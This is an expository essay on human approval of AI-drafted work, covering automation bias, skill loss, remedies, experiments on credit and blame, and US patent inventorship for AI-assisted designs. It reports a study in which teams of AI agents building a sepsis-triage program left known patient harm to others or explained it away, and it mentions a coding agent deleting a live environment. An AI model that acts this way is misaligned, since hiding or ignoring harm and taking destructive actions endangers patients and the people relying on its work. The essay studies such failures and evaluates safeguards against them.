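### Plausible presentation

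A fluent explanation can make wrong work more convincing. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, most assertions came with an explanatory comment. The comments did not improve the programmers' judgment overall, and poor comments made them more confident than no comment did. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes an earlier study in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations from an AI.

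*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The archive error would be quick to find if an AI drafting tool listed the assumed use and load of every floor, but not if it only explained why the beam sizes are efficient.

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people. Those who said they read AI-written code more carefully were much less likely to accept it because it "looks right", and they reported fewer hidden bugs in code they had accepted. Because these are self-reports, they do not establish that careful reading prevented the bugs.

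### Loss of skill

Approvers also need skills they may have had little chance to practise. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers and published it in 2026. The engineers built two features using Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the other worked without AI. Both groups then took a quiz on Trio.

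The engineers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score of the group without AI, though Anthropic describes it as 17% lower. It was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill an approver needs most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance.

The engineers' quiz scores seemed to depend on how they used AI. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, while the four who had it write everything averaged 39%. But these groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

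The trial measured a failure to gain a new skill, not the loss of an old one, and participants took the quiz straight after the work. Its results therefore apply more to a junior engineer who learns the job by approving AI drafts than to an experienced engineer who starts using them. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty", but that study did not measure any decline.

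### Rare errors and an example of 1,000 proposals

Errors are common in these experiments so that there are enough to count. Four of the seven scored emissions figures were wrong, about half the assertions were wrong, and the agent's first draft was wrong in four of six programming tasks. At work, an approver may go weeks without seeing a serious error and may gradually stop looking for them.

There is only slight experimental evidence that earlier results affect how carefully people check later ones. Programmers fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The much larger emissions experiment found no such effect, as participants did equally well on the later figures whether the first three had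 all been right or all wrong.

Developers' accounts of their habits are consistent with the idea that people check better tools less. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 75% said they read every line of AI-written code. In the *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* survey of 2026, only 25% said they read every line thoroughly before running it. The two studies covered different kinds of developers, so the drop may not reflect a change in behaviour over time.

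In a hypothetical example where approvers do become less watchful, an engineer approves 1,000 AI-drafted proposals. The firm then buys a better model, which makes fewer errors, but the engineer catches a smaller share of them.

| Illustrative numbers | Earlier model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved or rejected | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flawed proposals | 30 | 5 |
| Share the approver catches | 60% | 20% |
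| Flaws stopped | 18 | 1 |
| Flaws that pass | 12 | 4 |

The work is safer with the better model, because 4 flaws pass instead of 12. Without any approver, 5 would pass, so nearly all the improvement comes from the model. The approver has stopped 1 flaw instead of 18 but is still responsible for every proposal that goes ahead. At 20 proposals a day, the approver used to find a flaw about every three days and now finds one in ten weeks.

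A better model does not guarantee safer work, however. The number of flaws that pass is:

*N* × *f* × (1 − *c*)

Here *N* is the number of proposals, *f* the share that are flawed, and *c* the share of flawed proposals that the approver catches. If the new model had produced 15 flawed proposals and the approver had caught only 10% of them, 13 or 14 would have passed, more than before. A firm that tracks only the model's error rate would miss this increase, because that rate would have halved.

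### The belief that someone else will check

People in a group may each do less about a problem because someone else could deal with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The firms that stamped the Hyatt shop drawings without calculating the connection are a likely example. People can rely on automatic checks in the same way. Despite the warning that the supplied checks were incomplete, one programmer in the coding-agent experiment said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

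Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured diffusion of responsibility in teams of only AI agents. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

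With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams than for the single agent. The teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Some agents left the problem to others or explained it away. Across the five models tested, these differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage.

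In a second task, a program to recommend news articles, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller, and differences in testing and fixing explained it less well. On the sepsis task, there was almost no gap with two older models.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

If people often miss errors, a rule that a person must approve an AI's work may do harm by making the work look safer than it is. The policy scholar Ben Green made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), on the grounds that people generally cannot provide the oversight such policies expect. The policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing out that a person has the final say. They also let the agency and the vendor shift the blame to that person, who becomes what Elish called a moral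 crumple zone.

Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review its case. Green did not suggest that agencies should let algorithms decide alone.

The argument fits the 1,000 proposals well. With the better model, the firm could advertise that a licensed engineer approves every design. The claim would be true, but it would suggest far more protection than stopping one flaw provides. If one of the four remaining flaws injured someone, the engineer's signature would draw attention to the engineer rather than to whoever chose the model and set the workload.

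A defender of human oversight can reply that a weak check is better than none and that checks can improve. The one flaw the approver stopped could have killed someone. The programmers fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Design professionals also have more training and more power to refuse than many of the officials Green had in mind, and a legal duty to check gives them grounds to demand more time.

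This reply succeeds against anyone who would abolish human approval, but it does not justify requiring only a signature. It holds only if approvers have the conditions to do well and someone finds out whether they do, which is close to what Green asked for. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiment that leaving final approval to the user is not enough to establish meaningful human responsibility. A firm cannot answer Green well unless it knows roughly what share of flaws its approvers catch.

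### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to have approvers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people stop and think before they can go on. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs in 2021 and found that the designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) that people tended to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

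Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments improved accuracy. This approach also requires people to decide without seeing the AI's answer.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a related method, in which people answer questions after seeing the AI's work. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with an error in three of the plans. One group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a step changed or failed, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The first group accepted flawed work less often than the second. But after the researchers corrected for multiple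 comparisons, none of the three groups accepted flawed work at a significantly different rate from the control group.

The summary of that paper says the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is a stronger claim than these results support. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, people who answered that question gave less accurate feedback than the control group.

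Deciding before seeing the proposed answer is practical for a single number. An engineer who wrote down the expected load on each floor before opening the schedule would have to think about the archive's load. Doing this for a full drawing set would mean doing the design twice, so the approver would have to limit it to the few decisions that matter most.

### Planted errors and smaller batches

An office could also plant flaws in the work it sends to approvers. In the example, adding 25 planted flaws to the better model's 5 real ones would bring the total back to 30. Approvers would have more reason to stay alert, and the office could measure what share of the planted flaws they caught. The measurement would be useful only if the planted flaws were as hard to find as real ones. The office would also have to remove every planted flaw before the work went out.

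Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, tested planted errors in a programming course with 917 students. When a student's prompt produced correct code, the platform usually swapped it for a version with a small bug. Students were more likely to succeed on their next attempt after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own prompt. Some said the exercise had made them more careful. But the platform told them when the code had failed its tests, so although they practised repairing faults, the study does not show that they learned to notice them unprompted.

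The programmers improved between the two halves of the coding-agent experiment, and this is better evidence because those silent defects came without a warning. Seeing which of their solutions had failed may have taught them what to look for. However, every participant got this feedback, so practice alone could explain the gain. Some also began to suspect traps, which would help in real work only if the suspicion lasted.

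The evidence for reviewing work in smaller batches is weaker. Developers interviewed for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) often divided large tasks into small steps that they could review one at a time, but the interviews did not test whether this made them miss fewer faults. In the drone experiment, students chose less accurately when they had more designs to compare. This is partly because a random guess is right half the time with 2 options but only about 6% of the time with 16. Each set also came with a different design problem, which may have affected accuracy too.

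### A second reviewer or a named person in charge

A second reviewer is the most familiar remedy, and Amazon reportedly considered a version of it for junior engineers' AI-assisted changes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces group review of software back to formal inspections at IBM in the 1970s. Michael Fagan, who invented these inspections, gave each participant a set role and reported that in some cases the inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing. Later research found that reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone, not in the meeting. A second reviewer is therefore likely to add more by reading the work independently than by looking over the first reviewer's conclusions.

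In the AI teams, Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the project manager review everyone. None of these reliably made the teams as safe as the single agent, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably work either.

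Putting one agent in charge of safety worked better. This lead had to make sure the finished program was safe, and could fix problems in any file, whoever had written it. In the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was about 26 percentage points higher in teams with a safety lead than in ordinary teams, averaged over the models. The gain was about 32 points when the project manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. Combining the lead with the document was also the most reliable approach in the news task, though it only partly closed the gap for one model.

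The result may not carry over to people. All the agents were Claude models, which may keep to their assigned tasks more strictly than a human colleague would, and they had no licence or reputation to lose. The two goals also conflicted, so a team that caught more sepsis cases spent more money. The safety lead may have changed the team's priorities as much as its ability to find errors. Research on people offers some indirect support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

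The person named as responsible also needs to check the work. Jack Gillum was the engineer of record for the Hyatt Regency, with full authority over the structural design, yet the walkway connection was approved without a calculation. The AI safety lead had the more specific job of making sure that the complete system worked safely. An equivalent instruction to an engineer would list the connections and loads to recalculate and allow time to do it.

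## Experiments on how observers divide credit and blame

An approver's reputation depends on how colleagues, clients and the public judge their part in the work, as well as on how carefully they checked it. Psychologists study such judgments mainly with vignettes, short invented stories whose versions differ in one detail, such as whether a worker's partner was an AI system or a person. Participants read randomly assigned versions, so researchers can attribute a consistent difference in answers to that detail. Participants may still treat a real colleague differently than their answers suggest.

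### Credit for an AI partner's work

*Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) reports a survey of 155 people at IBM, where all three authors work. Each respondent imagined writing a document for work with a partner, which was an AI system for 77 of them and a colleague for 78. They decided how to share authorship for each of 18 contributions by the partner, on a scale from −3 (the respondent is the sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

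| Partner's contribution | AI partner | Human partner | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | Yes |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | No |
| Writes about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 | Yes |
| Writes most of the text | 0.59 | 1.19 | Yes |
| Writes the complete text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 | Yes |
| Writes the complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 | No |

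Partners received more credit the more they wrote, and more for changing the content than for improving its form. An AI that wrote a complete text on its own initiative also received more than one that wrote it on request. In 15 of 17 comparisons, the AI received less credit than a colleague who made the same contribution, and 11 of those differences were statistically significant. An eighteenth comparison, in which the partner gave no help, was only an attention check. Respondents explained that a person had to start the work, decide to publish it and answer for it. Some also gave weight to the effort a person puts into writing, but nobody mentioned effort by the AI.

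An engineer who asks an AI system for a complete report and then approves it is in a similar position to the respondents who asked for a complete text. A score near 2 means the AI is the main author and the person belongs in the acknowledgements. Some respondents wrote that human review should increase the person's share, but the survey did not vary whether anyone had reviewed the text, so it cannot show how much credit respondents would give for a careful check.

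The respondents were also judging their own share, not somebody else's, and nearly a third of them developed, designed or studied generative AI as part of their job. Small differences between scores mean little, since two almost identically worded questions about asking the AI for the full text averaged 1.85 and 2.05.

### Blame when nobody knows who made the mistake

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), 1,801 people in four experiments read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. One member was a person, and the other was either an AI system or another person. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but the story did not reveal which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility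 on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher score meant more responsibility for the first member.

In every experiment, participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI than when it was another person. Participants judging an employee who had worked with another person gave the employee an average of 51 points out of 100 for a serious error and 54 for a minor one. When the partner was an AI, the average was about 65 for both. Participants who imagined themselves in the team did the same. In the first experiment, they gave themselves 41 points when working with a colleague and 48 when working with an AI, which still left the AI with slightly more than half.

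Psychologists often report the size of such an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effects ranged from 0.24 in the first experiment to 0.71 for the serious error in the second. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their analysis plans in advance, but the effect went in the same direction all four times, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

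They attribute the effect to autonomy, meaning how free each team member seemed to choose what to do. In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the human's share rose. But participants rated autonomy just after dividing the responsibility, so they may have chosen ratings that fitted their division.

The slider may also have exaggerated the effect. Participants could not assign points to the bank's managers or the AI's developer, so anyone who thought that a machine cannot be responsible for anything had to give the human all 100. Answers also varied much more for teams with an AI than for teams of two humans, where most people stayed fairly near the middle. The average of 65 for the mixed team therefore combines widely differing answers.

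### Blame when the story says who chose the harmful act

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) removed the uncertainty about who did what. In their stories, one party gives an instruction and the other hacks into bank accounts. Participants in the UK and the US rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other. The ratings below come from two experiments with about 160 people each.

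| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells an AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| A person tells an AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| An AI tells a person to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 57 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | 94 | 25 |

When the instruction left the method open, participants put more blame on whoever chose to hack and did so, whether that was the person or the AI. When the instruction specified hacking, they blamed the person more than the AI, whether the person gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw an AI acting on a detailed order as a tool, but expected a person to be able to refuse.

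All four differences were statistically significant, ranging from 0.48 to 1.80 standard deviations. This measure is based on the difference between each participant's two ratings, so it is not directly comparable with the effect sizes from the loan experiments.

These results are compatible with those of Nyilasy and colleagues. People mostly blame the party that chose the harmful act if they know which one did, and otherwise tend to assume that the human had more choice.

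A further experiment added the AI's developer to the story, a company that had either skipped its security tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer as a major cause of the losses and rated the user lower than in the earlier stories, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of AI in hiring, found that participants who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their judgments blamed the AI less than those who did not.

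Results in other fields are mixed. According to Carro and Lagnado's review of earlier research, people blamed automated systems more than humans for accidents with self-driving vehicles, blamed the two about equally in healthcare, and blamed a farming robot less than a person or company that made the same decision.

### How closely the stories resemble approving a design

No one in these stories acts as an approver, meaning someone who sees a proposal and lets it go ahead. The loan team made its decisions jointly. The user who asked for money did not know that the AI would hack banks and therefore had no chance to stop it.

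That user is more like the Amazon engineers whose coding agent, Kiro, deleted a live environment. If observers judged that case as Carro and Lagnado's participants judged the hacking, they would blame Kiro more than the engineers, although Amazon called it "user error". But they might judge it differently, because many participants explained their ratings by citing intention or broken rules, and the deletion was a mistake rather than a crime like hacking a bank.

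An engineer who seals an AI-drafted beam schedule has a clear opportunity to refuse it, which should increase the engineer's blame if something goes wrong. But a wrong load is much harder to notice than a plan to rob a bank. An experiment on approval would have to vary how visible the flaw was, how much time the approver had, and whether the employer would have accepted a refusal. Nyilasy and colleagues propose testing whether requiring a human to approve the AI's work changes how people divide responsibility.

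Bail decisions are closer to approval, because an adviser can recommend a decision that someone else accepts or rejects. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) used them to compare AI and human advisers and decision-makers, and found that people assigned similar levels of blame and praise to AI and human agents. This is hard to reconcile with the loan experiments. The results may differ because people in the bail study rated agents without having to divide a fixed amount of responsibility.

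### The competence penalty

Observers can also think less of people for using AI when nothing has gone wrong. In an experiment by Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), published in *Research*, 1,026 engineers evaluated the same piece of Python code. Those who were told that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. LeadDev, a site for software managers, mistakenly reported that the engineers had rated the code itself 9% worse.

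Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports an average competence rating of 6.80 on an 11-point scale without AI and 6.18 with it, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. Ratings of the code's quality did not differ significantly. The engineers apparently thought the work was equally good but took the use of AI as a sign that its author was less able.

AI use lowered the competence rating by 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men. The gap between these two drops is less certain than most accounts of the study suggest. If the groups were of equal size, the published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.25 points for the gap:

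(0.83 − 0.41) ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.7

Researchers usually want a ratio of about 2 before they rule out chance. The penalty for men is smaller but also appears to be real, although Gai said in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* that men's ratings had stayed the same.

The engineers also estimated how much the author had contributed to the AI-assisted code. On average, they credited women with 35% of the work and men with 40%. Fortune (2026) described a similar comparison of identical CVs made with AI. Readers were twice as likely to doubt the woman's competence as the man's. One reader excused the man by saying he "just needed a bit of help putting it together".

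### A later test at Microsoft

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, found no such penalty at Microsoft. They asked 447 software engineers to review four pieces of code, two with the sentence "AI was used to assist with code generation" and two with a sentence stating that nobody had used AI.

| | Acar and colleagues | Butler and colleagues |
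|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,026 engineers | 447 Microsoft engineers |
| Experience with AI | 41% of the company's engineers had tried its AI coding assistant | 97.8% of participants used AI to write code |
| Code reviewed by each person | One piece | Four pieces, two of them labelled as AI-assisted |
| Other detail varied | Author's gender | Author's seniority |
| Effect of AI label on rated competence, in standard deviations | −0.31 | −0.03 |

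The smaller sample does not explain the difference. Each engineer reviewed code both with and without the AI label, and Butler and colleagues calculated that this gave their study a better than 99% chance of detecting a penalty as large as the earlier one, which would have been about −0.28 on their scale. Their 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.13 to +0.06, so a small penalty is still possible.

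The wording is also an unlikely explanation, since both experiments described the AI as helping a human author. A more serious concern is that participants may have missed the label, which at Microsoft was one sentence in the message describing the change. The researchers did not ask participants whether they had noticed it. If only a third of the engineers noticed the label, and the true penalty among them was 0.28, the average effect would be about 0.09, which lies within the confidence interval. Some participants certainly noticed, since 28 of 238 reviews with written feedback mentioned AI when the label said the author had used it, compared with 7 of 236 when it said the author had not.

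Experience with AI offers a better explanation. In the earlier experiment, the penalty came almost entirely from engineers who had not adopted AI themselves. They lowered the competence rating by 0.46 standard deviations, while adopters lowered it by only 0.02. Only 2.2% of the Microsoft participants never used AI to write code. If users and non-users there behaved like those in the earlier experiment, the overall penalty would be:

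0.022 × 0.46 + 0.978 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03 standard deviations

This matches what Butler and colleagues found. It does not prove that using AI makes people more tolerant, because engineers who already approved of AI may have adopted it sooner, and the two companies differ in other ways. But the calculation shows that the experiments need not contradict each other, and it suggests that the penalty will shrink where nearly everyone uses AI.

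The Microsoft study did find another bias, against junior engineers. Reviewers rated the same code lower for quality, readability and security when its author was listed as a "Level 1 Engineer" rather than a "Principal Engineer". They also rated the junior author's competence 0.18 standard deviations lower. Seniority had no significant effect on how many comments they left or whether they would recommend hiring the author. The comparison with the AI label is not entirely fair, because the page displayed the author's title prominently beside a name and photo. Butler and colleagues kept the authors' gender ambiguous, so their study does not show whether the larger penalty for women had disappeared.

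### Disclosure and trust

Research outside software is less reassuring about disclosure. Butler and colleagues summarise thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, on tasks ranging from analytics to creative writing, in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who did not. Trust fell even when the AI had only proofread the work. The loss was smaller among people who favoured technology, but it remained. This is some evidence that the penalty will not disappear as AI spreads, though people who favour technology do not necessarily use AI every day at work.

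In journalism, the effect is less consistent. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of 47 studies, found that attributing a story to AI mostly either had no effect on its credibility or had an effect that depended on the topic and the wording of the label. The results for trust were similar, though several studies found that trust fell.

People may hide their use of AI because they expect a penalty, whether or not they would suffer one. In a survey of 919 engineers that accompanied the competence experiment, 61% of those who expected almost no penalty from their manager had adopted AI, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. Most expected little penalty, and the average was below 2 on a 7-point scale for both women and men, though slightly higher for women. The survey cannot establish that fear kept people from using AI, because those who disliked the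 tool for other reasons may also have expected their managers to disapprove. Still, the result fits reports that some Linux kernel contributors left out the Assisted-by tag because they feared a backlash.

Gai therefore advises employers not to force people to disclose AI use, and suggests removing the label or giving it a positive meaning. Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre, interviewed in the same article, thought people should continue to disclose for now. For code and designs, disclosure gives reviewers a useful warning, which supports McDonough's view. An employer could reduce the harm by showing the label to reviewers but leaving it out of performance appraisals.

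### Whether credit falls more than blame

These studies bear indirectly on the claim that using AI costs people credit for good results without sparing them blame for bad ones. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested that claim directly. In 2023, 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore read about Robin, a fictional character who either wrote a blog post by hand or generated it with a large language model, then skimmed it and published it. The post contained useful information in some versions and harmful disinformation in others. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved from 0 to 100.

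In all versions of the story, participants gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. This was true even without AI, so the difference alone does not show an effect of AI. Credit and blame were also rated on separate scales, so the two ratings are hard to compare. The change in each rating when Robin used a standard model instead of writing by hand is more informative. Credit fell by 19 points in the UK, 25 in the US and 12 in China. Blame rose by 11 points in the UK, while the changes in the US (up 5) and China (down 3) could have been due to chance. Singapore is missing from this comparison because a programming error spoiled its versions without AI.

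This supports the asymmetry fairly well. Using the model clearly reduced credit in all three countries but did not clearly reduce blame in any of them. When Robin used a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing, the loss of credit largely disappeared, and credit was not significantly different from credit for writing by hand. Some participants explained that the model had drawn on Robin's work. By the same reasoning, architects might keep more credit for drawings by a model trained on their own past projects.

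In these experiments, the closest case to rubber-stamping is publishing a text after skimming it. But Robin skims the post in every version, so the study compares a careless user of AI with a careless writer and doesn't test how observers judge an approver who checks thoroughly. If Robin had spent a day verifying the facts, observers might have restored some of the credit for the useful post and assigned less blame for the harmful one.

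An older experiment suggests the opposite. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had 149 people at a German university solve picture puzzles in 2019. Each participant then chose whether to let their own answers or a substitute's determine a third person's payment. The substitute was another participant for some, and for others an algorithm with the same error rate as the people in the room. The third person could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, depending on the choice and the result.

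Participants who delegated to the algorithm lost no reward when it succeeded, and they were blamed less when it failed. After a failure, they received €1.30 on average, compared with €0.85 for those whose own answers had failed. Delegating to another person made no significant difference to the reward after a failure.

The evidence for protection from blame is weak. The €0.45 difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues did not directly test whether delegating to a machine helped more than delegating to a person. The task also removed the usual reason for reducing credit, which is saved effort, because everyone had completed the puzzles before learning that they could delegate. Nobody could inspect the algorithm's answers and reject a bad one, as an approver can.

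The credit and blame an AI user receives depend on whom they are compared with. Robin received less credit than someone who wrote the post alone. In the IBM survey, however, people who asked an AI for a complete text kept slightly more credit than people who asked a colleague for one. In the loan experiments, a worker paired with an AI received more blame than one paired with a person. AI users therefore seem to receive both more credit and more blame than people who rely on a colleague, perhaps because observers regard the human as in charge. The asymmetry appears in comparisons with someone who did the work alone. This comparison across studies is tentative because the studies used different tasks and scales.

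### What observers ought to judge

A common judgment may still be unfair, but a lower rating for someone who used AI is not always biased. If an engineer submits good code and mentions that AI helped, the code is weaker evidence of what the engineer can do unaided. A reviewer may reasonably be less sure of the engineer's skill without concluding that it is poor. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the job. An employer who needs someone to check AI-written code should care more about whether the engineer can find its faults, which neither the submitted code nor the mention of AI shows.

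This defence does not justify a larger penalty for women, because the code and the help from AI were the same. It only partly justifies the effect of seniority at Microsoft, because a senior title is some evidence of an engineer's ability but does not make identical code more readable.

Observers who blame the human by default may also be unfair. Nyilasy and colleagues call this tendency a positive side effect of AI, since someone at least takes responsibility, but warn that it could make scapegoats of employees. Working beside an AI does not in itself make a person more blameworthy, and the loan stories gave no sign that the human could have recognised or prevented the error. Giving the AI half the responsibility is not obviously fairer if, as some philosophers argue, a machine cannot be blamed.

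Such intuitions can have legal consequences because, as Carro and Lagnado point out, decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense. Their last experiment is a reason for caution. Separate groups of participants read two versions of a story in which the user gave the same instruction. When the story described the AI as a single system that chose to hack banks, participants rated the user's blame at 50 out of 100. When a language model directed a second AI tool to do the hacking, they rated it at 28.

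## Patents and copyright: whom the law names as creator

Participants in an experiment can give a team member more or less credit, but a patent application has to name its inventors, and a work needs an author to be copyrighted. Both kinds of credit are worth money. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. Copyright lets its owner stop others from copying a work such as a drawing or a program.

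Suppose a mechanical engineer needs a lighter bracket to hold a pump on a steel frame. The engineer gives an AI system the pump's weight and the space available, and asks for the lightest bracket that will carry the load. The system produces fifty candidates, each with a drawing. The engineer picks candidate 31, whose branching ribs make it 40% lighter than the old bracket, and moves two fixing holes so that a spanner can reach the bolts. The engineer's employer wants to patent the bracket and own the copyright in the drawings.

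### Conception and the human inventor

Under US law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention. Courts traditionally define conception as forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A goal or a research plan is not enough to make someone an inventor, and reduction to practice, which means building the invention and showing that it works, normally isn't either.

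A patent application ends with numbered claims, each defining something the patent would protect. For the bracket, claim 1 might cover the branching ribs, and claim 2 the same bracket with the holes in their new positions.

Under US patent law, an AI system cannot be an inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this by filing two patent applications that named an AI system, DABUS, as sole inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, ruled against him because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. Brooks Kushman's *AI Inventorship and the Emerging Global Consensus* (2026) recounts that the court saw no need to "ponder these metaphysical matters" of machine creativity. The court did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help.

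### The patent office's two answers

The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (February 2024) required a person who used AI to contribute significantly to the claimed invention to be named as an inventor. The office took its test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about joint inventors. Each inventor had to contribute significantly to the conception, make a contribution that was significant relative to the full invention, and do more than explain what was already well known.

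*Inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (Kim, Kumar and Sked, 2024) illustrates the test with two engineers at a toy company who ask an AI system to design a transaxle (a combined gearbox and axle) for a model car. Each version of the example has a counterpart for the bracket.

| What the toy engineers did | Inventors under the 2024 test? | Counterpart for the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for an original design, reviewed it and accepted it | No | Picking candidate 31 |
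| Built that design exactly, in steel, a common material for such parts | No | Moving the holes to make room for a spanner |
| Experimented with another AI design, rearranged its parts and designed a new clip to fasten it | Yes | Redesigning the holes and nearby ribs so that the bracket carries its load in a new way |

Under the 2024 guidance, recognising the value of an AI system's output did not necessarily make someone an inventor, especially if other people with ordinary skill would recognise it too. Choosing among fifty candidates takes more judgment than accepting a single design, but most engineers would pick the same bracket from a table of weights and strengths. A prompt written to draw out a particular solution could have counted as a significant contribution. However, Kim and colleagues gave "routine or expected inputs" as an example of an insignificant one, and the pump's weight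 is such an input.

The engineer would therefore probably have failed on both claims. Moving the holes contributed nothing to claim 1. For claim 2, the office would have compared the new hole positions with the whole bracket, including the ribs. Leaving room for a spanner is also ordinary practice.

On 28 November 2025 the USPTO withdrew this test. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the *Pannu* factors only among human collaborators. It treats an AI system as an instrument, like laboratory equipment or a database, and someone who uses one without human collaborators is the inventor if they conceived the invention in the traditional sense.

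The new test is harder for the engineer to pass if it is applied strictly. A significant contribution to a claim used to be enough, but now the engineer must have conceived everything in it, because no other person could have conceived the rest. A more generous reading treats the AI system's ideas like those an inventor finds in a book. The guidance cites earlier decisions that let inventors use "the services, ideas, and aid of others", and it accepts that AI systems may generate ideas and still be tools. On this reading, the engineer conceived candidate 31 by studying it until they had a complete and settled idea of it.

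The generous reading applies those decisions too broadly. In one of them, Samuel Morse had consulted experts and used what they told him to develop the telegraph. The bracket engineer, however, received ribs that the system had already designed. The engineer had only a goal before the system ran, and then learned the system's solution rather than forming one.

Even so, examiners would probably accept an application naming only the engineer, because they presume that the people named are the true inventors. Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the new guidance to a change of administration rather than a change in the law, and expect examiners to apply the same court decisions more flexibly and grant more patents. According to the USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources*, the office has also moved the transaxle example to an archive of materials that "are not current". The new guidance has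 no worked example to replace it.

### A patent that nobody can correct

Courts may be stricter than the patent office. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese report on an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, says the guidance does not bind judges, who had not ruled on its approach by mid-November. It predicts that more companies accused of infringing a patent will argue that no human invented the product. Such a company would have good reason to demand the engineer's prompts, just as Brian Mitchell's opponents had reason to look up the citations in his chart.

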